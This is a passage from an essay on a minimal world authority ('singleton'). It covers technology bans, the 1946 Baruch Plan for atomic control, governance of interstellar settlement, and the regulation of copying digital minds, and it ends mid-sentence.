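| Expert body with a veto for states | Months or years | Few bans without good evidence, but a state can protect its own weapon | Narrow, because many parties must agree |
| Enforcer's discretion | Hours or days | Could go either way, with nobody to correct them | Widest |

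Giving every state a veto would probably make bans too easy to block. Even if each of 195 states were 99% likely to accept a justified ban, at least one would probably object. The state most likely to object would be the one building the weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting a conference settle objections, by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. A similar rule could let a ban go ahead unless, say, a third of states objected.

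The court's weakness is that it depends on the parties who come before it. An inventor would have a strong reason to argue that a technology is safe, the enforcer would have a strong reason to argue that it is dangerous, and it might be that neither knows. The charter would then need to set a burden of proof, and the screening example shows how much that choice matters. If the enforcer had to show that a technology was more likely than not to be catastrophic, one flag from a 99% accurate test would fall far short of that standard.

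No single design is both fast and narrow, but a combination might be. The enforcer could stop any technology for 90 days on its own authority. The hold would then end unless experts supported an extension and a court agreed that the technology met the criterion. A permanent ban would need the support of most states and would expire after ten years unless they renewed it.

An enforcer could abuse this arrangement by ordering one 90-day hold after another, so the charter should forbid a second hold without new evidence. A singleton could ignore that rule too, but the fixed date would at least make its disobedience obvious. People would find it harder to agree on whether it had interpreted a phrase like "dangerous technology" too broadly.

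### When the reasons are dangerous

Courts and expert bodies need to know why the enforcer wants a ban, but sometimes the explanation itself is dangerous. Bostrom describes the problem Szilard would have faced if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Few other physicists would have stopped publishing unless he told them why, but telling them would have let more people know how to build the bomb. If a government had closed the physics departments without explanation, thousands of clever people would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. Someone who opposed the ban might then have published the secret to show that the ban was useless.

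Nielsen gives the example of Ted Taylor, an American nuclear weapons designer, who told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb but refused to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design. The bomb would still have needed plutonium, which governments control. If the design had been the only obstacle, Taylor's warning might have been enough to remove it.

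A test that wrongly flags harmless technologies offers some protection, because a more accurate list of published bans would be more useful to murderers looking for a dangerous technology. In the screening example, someone who picked one of the 51 flagged technologies at random would have about a 2% chance of finding the dangerous one. After the second test, only three or four would remain banned, and the chance would rise to about 28%.

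An authority has less need for secrecy when classifying a technology as dangerous reveals little about how to make it. The EU must publish a list of AI models with systemic risk, but a model's name does not let anyone copy it. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention identify nerve agents publicly, but a name and a formula are not enough to make one. For a germ that anyone could produce from a short description, the authority might have to hide even what it had banned.

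Some governments have procedures for such cases. Under American patent law, the government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret for a year at a time, and the inventor can ask for compensation. British courts hear some national security evidence in private, with a security-cleared lawyer representing the person it concerns. A singleton could use a small closed court in the same way and publish only the number of bans, how long each lasted and how often the judges refused one. Outsiders could then tell if the judges approved every request. But the inventor of a banned technology would still not know whether it could have killed a billion people or would only have made inspections harder.

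## The Baruch Plan as an attempt at world control of one technology

In 1946 the United States wanted to put atomic energy under international control, so it had to decide how much to reveal about this dangerous technology. Other governments could not judge its plan without learning some of its secrets. The negotiations failed within a year, but governments have probably never come closer to giving a world authority one narrow function and leaving the rest to states.

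Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the American committee on atomic energy control and asked five consultants to work out a plan. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and David Lilienthal, who ran a government agency that owned dams and power stations. After seven weeks, the consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

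### A problem with "definable boundaries"

The consultants were hopeful because uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. An authority that controlled all the uranium would therefore control atomic weapons, and it could control thorium too in case some uranium went missing. Rich deposits occur only under special geological conditions, which limits the area the authority would have to watch.

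They wrote that the problem would be vastly more difficult if people could soon get atomic energy from clay or iron, which is close to Bostrom's scenario of a bomb made from glass and a battery. They did not expect this and wanted a system that only had to suit the next decade or two. Their boundary has lasted much longer. Even hydrogen bombs, which the United States first tested in 1952 and which release energy by fusing light atoms, need an ordinary atomic bomb to set them off.

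### Owning the dangerous work

The consultants first considered having states promise not to make bombs and international inspectors check that they didn't. They concluded unanimously that this offered no prospect of security. The same reactor can produce both power and plutonium, so inspectors would have to judge how its owner meant to use it. For one type of uranium enrichment plant, a single plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also have to keep track of scientists, and probably students.

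The consultants also worried that a purely negative job would attract the sort of men who had joined Prohibition squads. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they were inspecting, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

The Authority would avoid these problems by owning and running the dangerous work itself. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law, whatever they planned to do with the ore, and detecting a mine is much easier than detecting what its owners intend. The Authority's staff would build reactors and look for ore themselves, so they would probably know as much as anyone trying to evade them.

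| Field | Authority only | Open to states and their citizens, under licence |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Small commercial uses, with material from the Authority |
| Plants | Enriching uranium; making and separating plutonium | Small research reactors; power reactors using "denatured" fuel |
| Research | Atomic explosives | Everything else, including radioactive tracers in medicine |

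The consultants wanted to reserve tasks for the Authority only when security required it. This is the principle of subsidiarity, though they did not use the word.

### From uranium to electricity

Controlling even one metal would take a lot of work. The Authority would have to own or lease every useful deposit, compensate the previous owners and decide which mines to work when it did not need them all. It would also sell by-products such as radium. Its geologists would need the right to search any region again whenever new knowledge gave them a reason to.

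Making plutonium also produces a lot of heat, so the Authority would become an electricity producer. The consultants estimated that its own plants would have to generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from licensed reactors. Nuclear power stations now produce about 9% of the world's electricity. If the Authority owned half of that, it would be one of the largest electricity producers in the world, even though its purpose was to prevent atomic war.

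The Authority would choose the countries for these plants mainly for strategic reasons, so that no country had too many. According to the policy chapter of Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the host country could still pick the site and take over the electricity as it left the plant. Countries might bid against one another for the licensed power reactors, so that those with little coal or water power would get more of them.

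The Authority would also run the world's only lawful research on atomic explosives, because otherwise it might not recognise a new way to make a bomb. It would keep revising the boundary between safe and dangerous work, which would be difficult to draw. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might have to persuade the International Court to request access.

Acheson's committee described four stages for disclosing American atomic secrets. The United States would first reveal what other governments needed to discuss the plan. It would share most of the remaining science when the Authority was set up, industrial know-how when the Authority was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb when the Authority took over explosives research. The committee thought the first stage might save a well-equipped country as much as a year in a five-year bomb programme.

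All this supports the critics who say that an authority needs many powers to perform even a few functions. But nearly all of these powers concerned two metals, and most people would never have dealt with the Authority except perhaps through their electricity supply. Because the Authority would own and run the mines and plants, the consultants hoped it would need large-scale inspection only for raw materials. Its greater power in one field would therefore have let it interfere less in the rest of life. This works for uranium, but an authority could hardly own every laboratory able to grow a dangerous germ.

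Despite its powers, the Authority would not have been a singleton, because it would have had almost no armed force. Its monopoly would have depended on a balance of power among states. The consultants thought a military guard at its plants could be little more than a token. If a country seized the plants on its territory, the main protection would be that other countries had similar plants on theirs. Those countries would also have time to prepare, since the consultants expected the country that seized the plants to need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

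### How safe was the safe category?

Licensing power reactors depended on denaturing, which means mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element so that it still works as fuel but is hard to use as an explosive. Without denaturing, the Authority would have had to run the power reactors as well. Because isotopes are chemically alike, a government that diverted the fuel would need a large plant to separate them. The consultants thought it might take two or three years to turn the fuel from one power reactor into a few bombs. Research reactors were safer because, besides using denatured fuel, they would hold too little material to matter.

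Time magazine called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report, which the government published on 28 March 1946. Twelve days later the government released a statement by twelve atomic scientists, including Oppenheimer and another of the consultants. The statement, in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), explains that denaturing would not always prevent people from making a bomb, though it would make the bomb much less effective. Building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but nobody should count on even one year if a country might have secret plants. The scientists still expected denaturing to be useful as part of a wider system.

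Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, go further and write that denaturing is not technically possible. This is close to right for plutonium, since the United States exploded a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. But it is too sweeping for uranium, because most power reactors today use uranium that is less than 5% explosive isotope, and nobody can make a bomb from that without enriching it further.

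### Punishment and the veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), presented on 14 June 1946, kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and deliberately interfering with its work.

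Baruch wanted to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters, so that no permanent member could block punishment. Draft treaty clauses in a parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand would also have stopped governments from using a veto to obstruct inspection.

Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought Baruch was making too much of the veto. If a great power broke the treaty, they argued, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, and they could do so regardless of the Security Council's rules. This argument is persuasive when the violator is a great power, but the veto could have mattered more if a small state broke the treaty and a great power wanted to protect it, because the others might have been reluctant to act without the Council's approval.

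Baruch's speech also shows how hard it is to control only one weapon. He said that before a country gave up the bomb, it would need a guarantee against biological weapons and gas, and "perhaps - why not! - against war itself". The United States had a military reason to want such guarantees. It had shrunk its army after the war and could not have stopped a Soviet invasion of Europe with conventional forces, so the Soviet army would have counted for more without atomic bombs. Any authority that removes a single kind of weapon gives an advantage to whoever is strong in the others, and the countries that lose by this will want it to control those too.

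### The Soviet proposal

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first. According to a cable from the Australian Delegation at the United Nations (1946), states would promise never to use atomic weapons, would forbid anyone to make or keep them, and would destroy all stocks within three months. One committee would arrange exchanges of scientific information, and another would study policing and sanctions. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto.

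Gromyko's position on punishment was less clear. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports that he supported the principle that nations should punish violators within their own borders. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that at the end of July he denied favouring national action alone and said the Security Council could impose sanctions if necessary. He also thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection.

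In February 1947 he defended the Soviet proposal again, in a speech recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He argued that governments had already agreed to ban poison gas in war, so they could ban atomic weapons at once and work out the controls afterwards. Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, had answered this kind of argument the previous summer by listing earlier bans that had failed.

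Each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. Baruch's plan called for an early survey of the world's uranium, while the Americans would go on making bombs until the system was working. Wallace pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its research, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone had a reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

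### Why the negotiations failed

On 30 December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a refusal. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of atomic and hydrogen bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that there were more than enough causes for the failure. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and didn't want foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them diplomatic power and expected to keep their monopoly for years. The two governments were quarrelling over Europe and Iran. By the middle of 1946 the Americans had lost what hope they had of an agreement, and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

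Even with more goodwill, two problems would have remained. First, any order of stages favours one side, and a good compromise is hard to find when the two sides disagree about how much each stage is worth. Second, inspection thorough enough to assure the Americans that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme would also have revealed to them what to attack. A singleton that already existed could insist on inspection anyway, but states trying to create one by agreement would have to solve the inspection problem first.

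Some Americans wanted to impose the plan by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. But the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948. It also had little idea where the Soviet facilities were, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response.

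Zaidi and Dafoe draw several lessons from this history. The most hopeful is that a radical plan can become official policy if a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. Sceptics may support such a plan, as Baruch did, but only while it requires little sacrifice from their country. Experts can shape policy, though in 1946 the atomic scientists spent much of their effort on a separate fight over domestic control of atomic energy. Secrecy also did harm. Much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret" that would let the Soviet Union build a bomb, when the basic science was already public and the hard part was industrial.

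They also warn that atomic energy is an imperfect guide to artificial intelligence. Private companies lead AI development, the science is more open, and the technology has far more uses. Its dangers are harder to recognise and manage, and outsiders would find it harder to verify a government's AI work. Extra nuclear weapons add little once an arsenal can survive a first strike, whereas the strategic value of AI has no obvious limit. The delegates of 1946 had also just lived through a world war and seen what the bomb did to two cities. But the great powers now know more about one another than Truman and Stalin did, which should make an agreement easier.

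Verification may differ less between AI and atomic weapons than Zaidi and Dafoe suggest, because inspectors could track AI chips much as the Authority would have tracked uranium. But algorithms keep improving, so any limit on chips restricts AI less over time, while no discovery since 1946 has let anyone build an atomic bomb without uranium or material made from it.

### Possible, acceptable, stable

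The failure of the 1946 negotiations does not show that narrow world control cannot work. If Stalin would have refused any plan, the negotiations would have failed whether the consultants' design was good or bad, so their failure is no evidence against the design. Zaidi and Dafoe also advise against treating the outcome as the main evidence, because a single shock could have changed it.

The argument that narrow control was possible rests mainly on physics. The consultants identified a material that every bomb needed and few other industries used, and they were right that it would stay indispensable. Nobody tested whether an international staff could run the mines and plants without favouring their own countries.

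The plan was less acceptable than its ten votes out of twelve suggest. Of the ten, only the United States had a bomb to give up, and several of the others were American allies. The Soviet Union, whose consent mattered most, had reason to doubt that the Authority would be neutral. One Soviet scientific adviser expected any such organisation to be American in practice.

Stability is the hardest to judge, because the plan never took effect. Baruch estimated that a country that seized a plant might make a bomb within twelve months, while a country starting from nothing would need several years. Spreading plants around the world would therefore have brought more countries within a year of a bomb. If ten countries had plants, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of seizing them in any given year, the chance that at least one would do so within fifty years would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.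 The other countries would have had a clear warning and plants of their own, but they might have used those plants to start the arms race that the Authority was meant to prevent.

### Inspection without ownership

The system that governments later built left out the consultants' central idea. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021) counts the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty among the most important early initiatives after the Baruch Plan. The IAEA began work in 1957, and the treaty took effect in 1970.

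| | American plans of 1946 | Gromyko's plan | Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and plutonium plants | The Authority runs them | States keep them | States and companies keep them |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up at a late stage | States destroy them within three months | Five states may keep theirs, but must negotiate towards disarmament |
| Checking | Mostly by the Authority's own staff as they work | A committee works out methods | Inspectors check nuclear material, with wider access in states that agree to it |
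| Serious violations | Punishment; under Baruch's version, no veto | National punishment or Security Council action, with the veto | The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council, where the veto applies |

The later system is closer to Gromyko's plan than to Baruch's in that it leaves the plants with states and keeps the veto. But it lets five states keep their bombs, which neither plan would have allowed in the end. This helps explain why both superpowers could support it. They gave up little and made it harder for other countries to catch up.

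Today's non-proliferation system is a much weaker form of the control that the Baruch Plan proposed. The IAEA tries to stop nuclear weapons from spreading but has no power to stop nuclear-armed states from using them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a member can leave with three months' notice.

Many states that could have built nuclear weapons have not done so, although the consultants would probably have expected this system to collapse. Inspection is only part of the reason, because some states felt safe under American protection or gave in to American pressure. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined the treaty in 1991, and inspectors then confirmed, with the government's help, that the programme was over.

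Iraq is a better example of what the consultants feared. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre and checked the material Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The IAEA learned how large the programme was only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, and it later asked states to accept broader inspections.

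Inspectors did find evidence of a problem in North Korea, where their measurements in 1992 suggested that the government had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The government refused to let them see two suspected waste sites, and the IAEA reported the case to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

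## Whether space settlement can be left uncontrolled

Settlers in space could move away from countries that wanted to inspect them, whereas North Korea could only keep inspectors out. This matters because Bostrom doesn't count a government of the whole Earth as a singleton while independent colonies lie within reach.

A singleton would have two main reasons to control settlement. Colonies might grow into rivals, and if every empty place belongs to whoever gets there first, a race to claim territory might waste a large share of the resources in space.

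Rivalry could begin within the solar system. Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so industry in space could eventually dwarf industry on the ground. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a country that seized these resources first to Russia, whose territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Unlike Russia, the country would not have to attack anyone, because its factories would already be in space while latecomers still had to lift everything out of Earth's gravity.

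### Hanson's wildfire

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) gives the best-known account of the waste, an economic model in which stars and other rich places are "oases" in nearly empty space. A colony grows at an oasis for a while and then launches "seeds" towards other oases, though many seeds fail on the way. The model assumes that technology has stopped improving and that nothing travels faster than light. It also assumes that colonies have different goals and can act on them. Nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases, so the first seed to land at one keeps it.

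In simplified form, the number of seeds from one colony that survive the journey is

*G* = *R*(*s*) / (*C* × *A*),

where *R*(*s*) is what the colony has built up after staying for a time *s*, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. If each seed travels a distance *x* at speed *v*, the frontier advances at *x* / (*s* + *x*/*v*). The colonists who end up at the front are those who make this speed as high as possible while keeping *G* at 1 or more. If *G* were above 1, some of them could leave a little sooner or fly a little further, still replace themselves, and pull ahead. So at the front, however many seeds a colony launches, on average only one survives.

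This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it. Suppose all settlers travel 10 light-years at a time at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. Most stay 1,000 years at each star to enjoy it, but a few stay only 100. After 12,000 years, the minority has travelled 1,000 light-years and the others about 120, so the minority has taken every star between those distances.

Hanson compares the result of an uncontrolled race to settle space to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The race would not consume everything, because settlers would skip resources that take too long to exploit. The greater loss may be that nobody at the front stops to build a lasting civilisation.

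The model depends on many generations of settlers competing with one another. *Space races* points out that a civilisation could send probes over very long distances instead, with few generations and much less selection. Accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light, enough to send one to every galaxy we could reach, would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute.

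But rivals might go faster than 99% of the speed of light to arrive first. Raising a probe's speed to 99.9% takes about 3.5 times as much energy and gets it to a galaxy 100 million light-years away about 900,000 years sooner. Going to 99.99% more than triples the energy again and saves only another 90,000 years. Without rivals, these savings would hardly matter on such a long journey.

Enforceable property rights would remove the reason to hurry. A star's owner could wait for a cheaper ship, or never go, without losing the star. Hanson leaves this case to later research because he finds it hard to see how anyone could enforce such rights against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) claims only that a later version of the assumptions behind his predictions has at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants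 well.

### Eight and a half years

The nearest star is about 4.25 light-years away. If an inspector there reports that a colony is building forbidden weapons, Earth's reply arrives about 8.5 years later. A colony whose industry doubles every year will have grown about 360-fold by then. Soldiers sent in response at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive almost 47 years after the report.

Slow messages alone would not give the colony the upper hand. If its output doubled about every 15 years, as at today's pace, it would grow by only about half before the reply came. If the colony's industry and Earth's both doubled every year, a colony that started with a billionth of Earth's industry would still have a billionth when the soldiers landed. Hanson expects that later, richer expeditions could overrun disobedient colonists while the home system is growing and innovating quickly.

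But growth in one solar system must eventually slow down. If Earth's industry had stopped growing, the same colony would catch up after 30 doublings, about 17 years before the soldiers arrived. More distant colonies would have much more time.

*We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government* argues that if people leave Earth too early, the speed of light will split humanity into competing factions forever. This is a good argument about settling other stars but a weak one about Mars, which a signal can reach in 3 to 22 minutes and a ship in months. Spain governed the Philippines for three centuries, at first by letters that could take a year or more.

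### Control before departure or on board

To control settlers around other stars, then, a singleton must act before they leave or send an enforcer with them.

Suppose the top authority requires a licence for every interstellar launch. People at home can no longer leave without permission, but once settlers have gone they can live as they like. So can their great-grandchildren, who may have forgotten the reasons for the licence conditions. Officials who inspect the cargo can't tell from it what a colony will want in 500 years.

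Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent machine with a decisive strategic advantage over the colony that the probe founds. The machine would enforce a short code against seizing other people's resources, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It would also stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the machine. Otherwise the inhabitants would govern themselves.

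The machines could hardly consult one another. If they held a vote, ballots from the edge of the Milky Way would take about 50,000 years to reach a count at the centre, and the result would take as long to return. But the machines would all enforce the same code, so the arrangement would resemble the universal moral code that Bostrom counts as a singleton.

This would be a minimal singleton with very few functions but a great deal of surveillance. Forethought thinks each machine might have to monitor every large industrial facility in its star system and check how people use their computers. Pettit's objection to a kindly master would apply to everyone born there, and they could not escape by moving because the next star would have a machine too.

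Forethought accepts that a badly chosen code could last indefinitely, and that one bug could affect every colony if all the machines were alike. Using different designs would avoid a shared bug but make it more likely that at least one design was flawed. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the machines could enforce only the narrow code.

The machines would also have to be very reliable. If people settled 100 billion stars and one failure anywhere could destroy every settlement, a 90% chance of surviving a century would require each machine to have no more than about a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing in that time.

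### War, despotism and survival

In *Dark skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that space technology has already made nuclear war more likely, because long-range missiles travel through space, and that space colonies would add severe new threats. According to a critical review in The Space Review, he puts settlement in the same category as nuclear war and would delay it for several centuries, if not forever.

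Deudney fears that space settlement could lead to war between planets, and to despotism on Earth and in space. Colonies might end up with little in common with Earth and could turn asteroid defences against it. In a sealed settlement, whoever runs the air supply can threaten everyone inside. Deudney also worries that expansion would push Earth towards a single authoritarian state. A singleton set up to prevent war with the colonies could itself turn out to be such a state.

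In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford takes these dangers seriously but thinks better institutions could reduce them. He suggests giving the United Nations more responsibility for space or creating a World Space Agency, and eventually forming a federation of planets. He is replying to Deudney's opposition to settlement, but his argument doesn't support leaving settlers uncontrolled.

Many people who favour space settlement hope it would protect humanity from extinction. If an asteroid, a supervolcano or a nuclear war made Earth uninhabitable, a self-sufficient colony would survive. The EA Forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) agrees about such local disasters but points to others that could spread between stars. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light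 and destroy all matter in its path. Each new colony is another place where someone might start it.

Suppose that each century, every settlement has a 1% chance of dying out in a local disaster and a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a catastrophe that destroys all of them. If these events are independent and nobody resettles a dead colony, the risks are as follows.

| Settlements | Chance that local disasters destroy them all | Chance that one settlement destroys them all | Total risk per century |
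|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% | About 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.012% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 0.0031% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 1% | About 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost zero | More than 99.99% | More than 99.99% |

Three settlements are the safest here, and a thousand are no safer than one. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (JordanStone, 2026) also argues that some number of independent colonies is best, though nobody knows what it is. If physics rules out catastrophes that spread between stars, more colonies are always safer. JordanStone's estimate of the probability that such catastrophes are possible and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies from day to day between 20% and 70%.

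The first few settlements provide most of the protection against extinction, and they could all be in our solar system, where messages take minutes or hours. A singleton could therefore allow them while keeping them under ordinary supervision. These settlements would not protect people from a disaster that affected the whole solar system, but there may be plenty of time to prepare for one.

### Four rules and the Outer Space Treaty

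The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the foundation of space law, and the International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) opens its account of the legal framework with the treaty. It already includes parts of two of the rules a minimal singleton might use.

| Rule | What a singleton would have to do | Effect on settlers | What the treaty says |
|---|---|---|---|
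| Launch licence | Inspect ships and stop unlicensed ones | They need permission to leave but are free afterwards | Each state must authorise and supervise its own citizens and companies in space |
| Ban on certain weapons | Inspect colonies or send an enforcer with them | They live under permanent inspection | No weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or stationed elsewhere in space; no military bases or weapons tests on celestial bodies |
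| Allocation of territory before anyone leaves | Keep a register and remove squatters | They may settle only where they have a claim | No state may claim territory, and nobody assigns any |
| Temporary moratorium | Detect and stop every launch out of the solar system | Nobody may leave until it ends | Nothing; states are free to explore and use space |

The Outer Space Treaty has no body of its own to enforce it, and a state can leave with a year's notice. It doesn't ban conventional weapons in orbit. It also doesn't ban the nuclear missiles that worry Deudney, because those missiles only pass through space.

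Most recent work on space governance concerns nearer-term problems and relies on agreements. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (2026) reviews proposals for regulating mining on the Moon, such as environmental impact assessments and priority rights to resources, and predicts that a treaty will take a long time. *Space Sustainability* (2026) follows Elinor Ostrom in favouring many overlapping authorities, but argues that some should be able to monitor and enforce limits on debris and the use of orbits.

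On Mars, several settlements might have to share a fragile environment. Haqq-Misra (2026), in *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*, looks for lessons in the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and the Universal Postal Union, which helps mail cross borders. These bodies work because countries that want to exchange signals and letters need one another. A ship leaving for another star may never need anything from home again, so it may not have this reason to cooperate.

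Allocating territory in advance would address Hanson's race most directly. It may also be easier before anyone knows which stars will be valuable or who can reach them first. But a register of claims would do little unless someone could evict early squatters, so it would probably need an enforcer on every probe as well.

A moratorium would give people time to work out such rules, and may be easier to enforce than it sounds. Accelerating one kilogram to 99% of the speed of light takes at least the energy of 130 megatons of TNT, or nearly two days of the world's electricity. Hiding such a launch would be hard today, though much easier once industry had spread through the solar system. Slower probes need far less energy, but a later ship could overtake them. A probe at 1% of the speed of light would take 425 years to reach the nearest star. A ship that left 300 years later at 10% would arrive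 more than 80 years before it.

A temporary ban on distant settlement might become permanent. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson imagines a strong world government that has learned to restrain economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo these restraints and would lower the status of the people in charge, so the government would be tempted to ban distant settlement for good. He also points out that a single group that escaped and kept expanding could defeat the policy.

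### If defence is strong

A singleton would have less to fear from colonies if none of them could conquer another. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that invading a settled star takes far more resources than defending it, because the attacker has to carry everything across space while the defender can draw on a whole star system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that distant colonies have less to fight over, and that a defender could surround its star with dust. A one-milligram grain would hit a ship traveling at 99% of the speed of light with the energy of about 130 tonnes of TNT.

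An attacker could slow down before reaching the dust, or use a beam, which would not need to carry a crew. Hanson makes an exception for long-distance weapons, which someone who only wanted to destroy a colony might have enough resources to use. In 2025 JordanStone expected attackers to have the advantage, but by 2026 leaned towards defenders, which suggests that the question is unsettled.

Even a perfect defence against invasion would remove only the fear of conquest, not the risk of vacuum decay. It would also worsen the race for stars that Hanson describes, because whoever reached a star first could keep it, and the first division of the galaxy might then be permanent. A singleton that let people leave and later regretted it could do nothing, so the decision to let them leave matters more when defence is strong.

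It would also protect cruel governments. Forethought worries that a colony could create suffering on a far larger scale than factory farming, with nobody able to intervene. A singleton limited to preventing the devastation of civilisation would have no authority to stop settlers from leaving to found such a colony. By the time anyone at home learned of the suffering, the colony would be too well defended to reach.

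## Whether the copying of digital minds must be regulated

Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, could come to outnumber everyone else without the ships and long periods of time that settlers would need. Whoever controlled the computer could copy a mind like any other software, and the copy would start as an adult with all the original's skills. Few governments have ever limited how many children a person may have, because children take years to raise and most people want only a few. If minds could be copied, most of the world's population might change within a year under a singleton that did not regulate reproduction.

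### Thirty-three weeks

Suppose a digital mind and its copies keep copying themselves, so that their number doubles every week. After 33 weeks there are 2³³ minds, or about 8.6 billion, more than the number of humans. In the same time, an economy that doubles every year, far faster than any real one, grows by a factor of 2^(33/52), or about 1.55.

In the table, the population starts at 8 billion humans, and every mind gets one vote and a guaranteed minimum income fixed at a fifth of the original average.

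| Week | Copies | World output (start = 1) | Average income | Cost of the minimum, as a share of output | Copies' share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% | Almost zero |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1.49 | 132% | 15% | 12% |
| 33 | 8.6 billion | 1.55 | 75% | 27% | 52% |
| 36 | 69 billion | 1.62 | 17% | 119% | 90% |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1.70 | 1.2% | About 1,600% | 99% |

For thirty weeks everything seems to go well, and average income rises by a third. Six weeks later, the guaranteed minimum costs more than the whole world produces, and the copies of one mind can win any election.

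Bostrom, who thought copying might be even faster than this, concluded that a scheme paying such a minimum income would go bankrupt very quickly, however fast the economy grew. Settling space would not solve the problem, because even settlers spreading in all directions at the speed of light would reach only eight times the volume each time their travel time doubled, while the number of copies would double every week.

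But every copy needs a computer. At least one respondent to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, assumed that a digital mind would need about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as a human brain. If each of the world's 20 million or so leading AI chips performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they could run about ten million minds. The weekly doubling would use up all the chips in 23 weeks and then stop. If computing power doubled every year after that, the copies would take almost ten more years to reach 8.6 billion. Better software would shorten that time, but the problem would still be very different from reaching 8.6 billion in 33 weeks.

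Economic growth might also speed up. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that output could grow explosively if digital workers were cheap enough to run. Gizmodo reports Hanson's view that an economy of copied human minds might double every month. At that rate, average income in the example would fall below its starting level in about week 43 instead of week 32.

### The cheapest lawyer

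Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, explains why a few digital minds might keep copying themselves even as incomes fell. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who will agree to a copy if the copy would earn enough to find life worth living. The copy can start in debt and pay for its own computer out of its wages. If a few lawyers think this way, they will keep making copies until wages fall to about the lowest that any one of them will accept. Most other lawyers will then be out of work, and a large share of those still working may be copies of the same lawyer.

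The economics is older than computers. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the pre-industrial economy as

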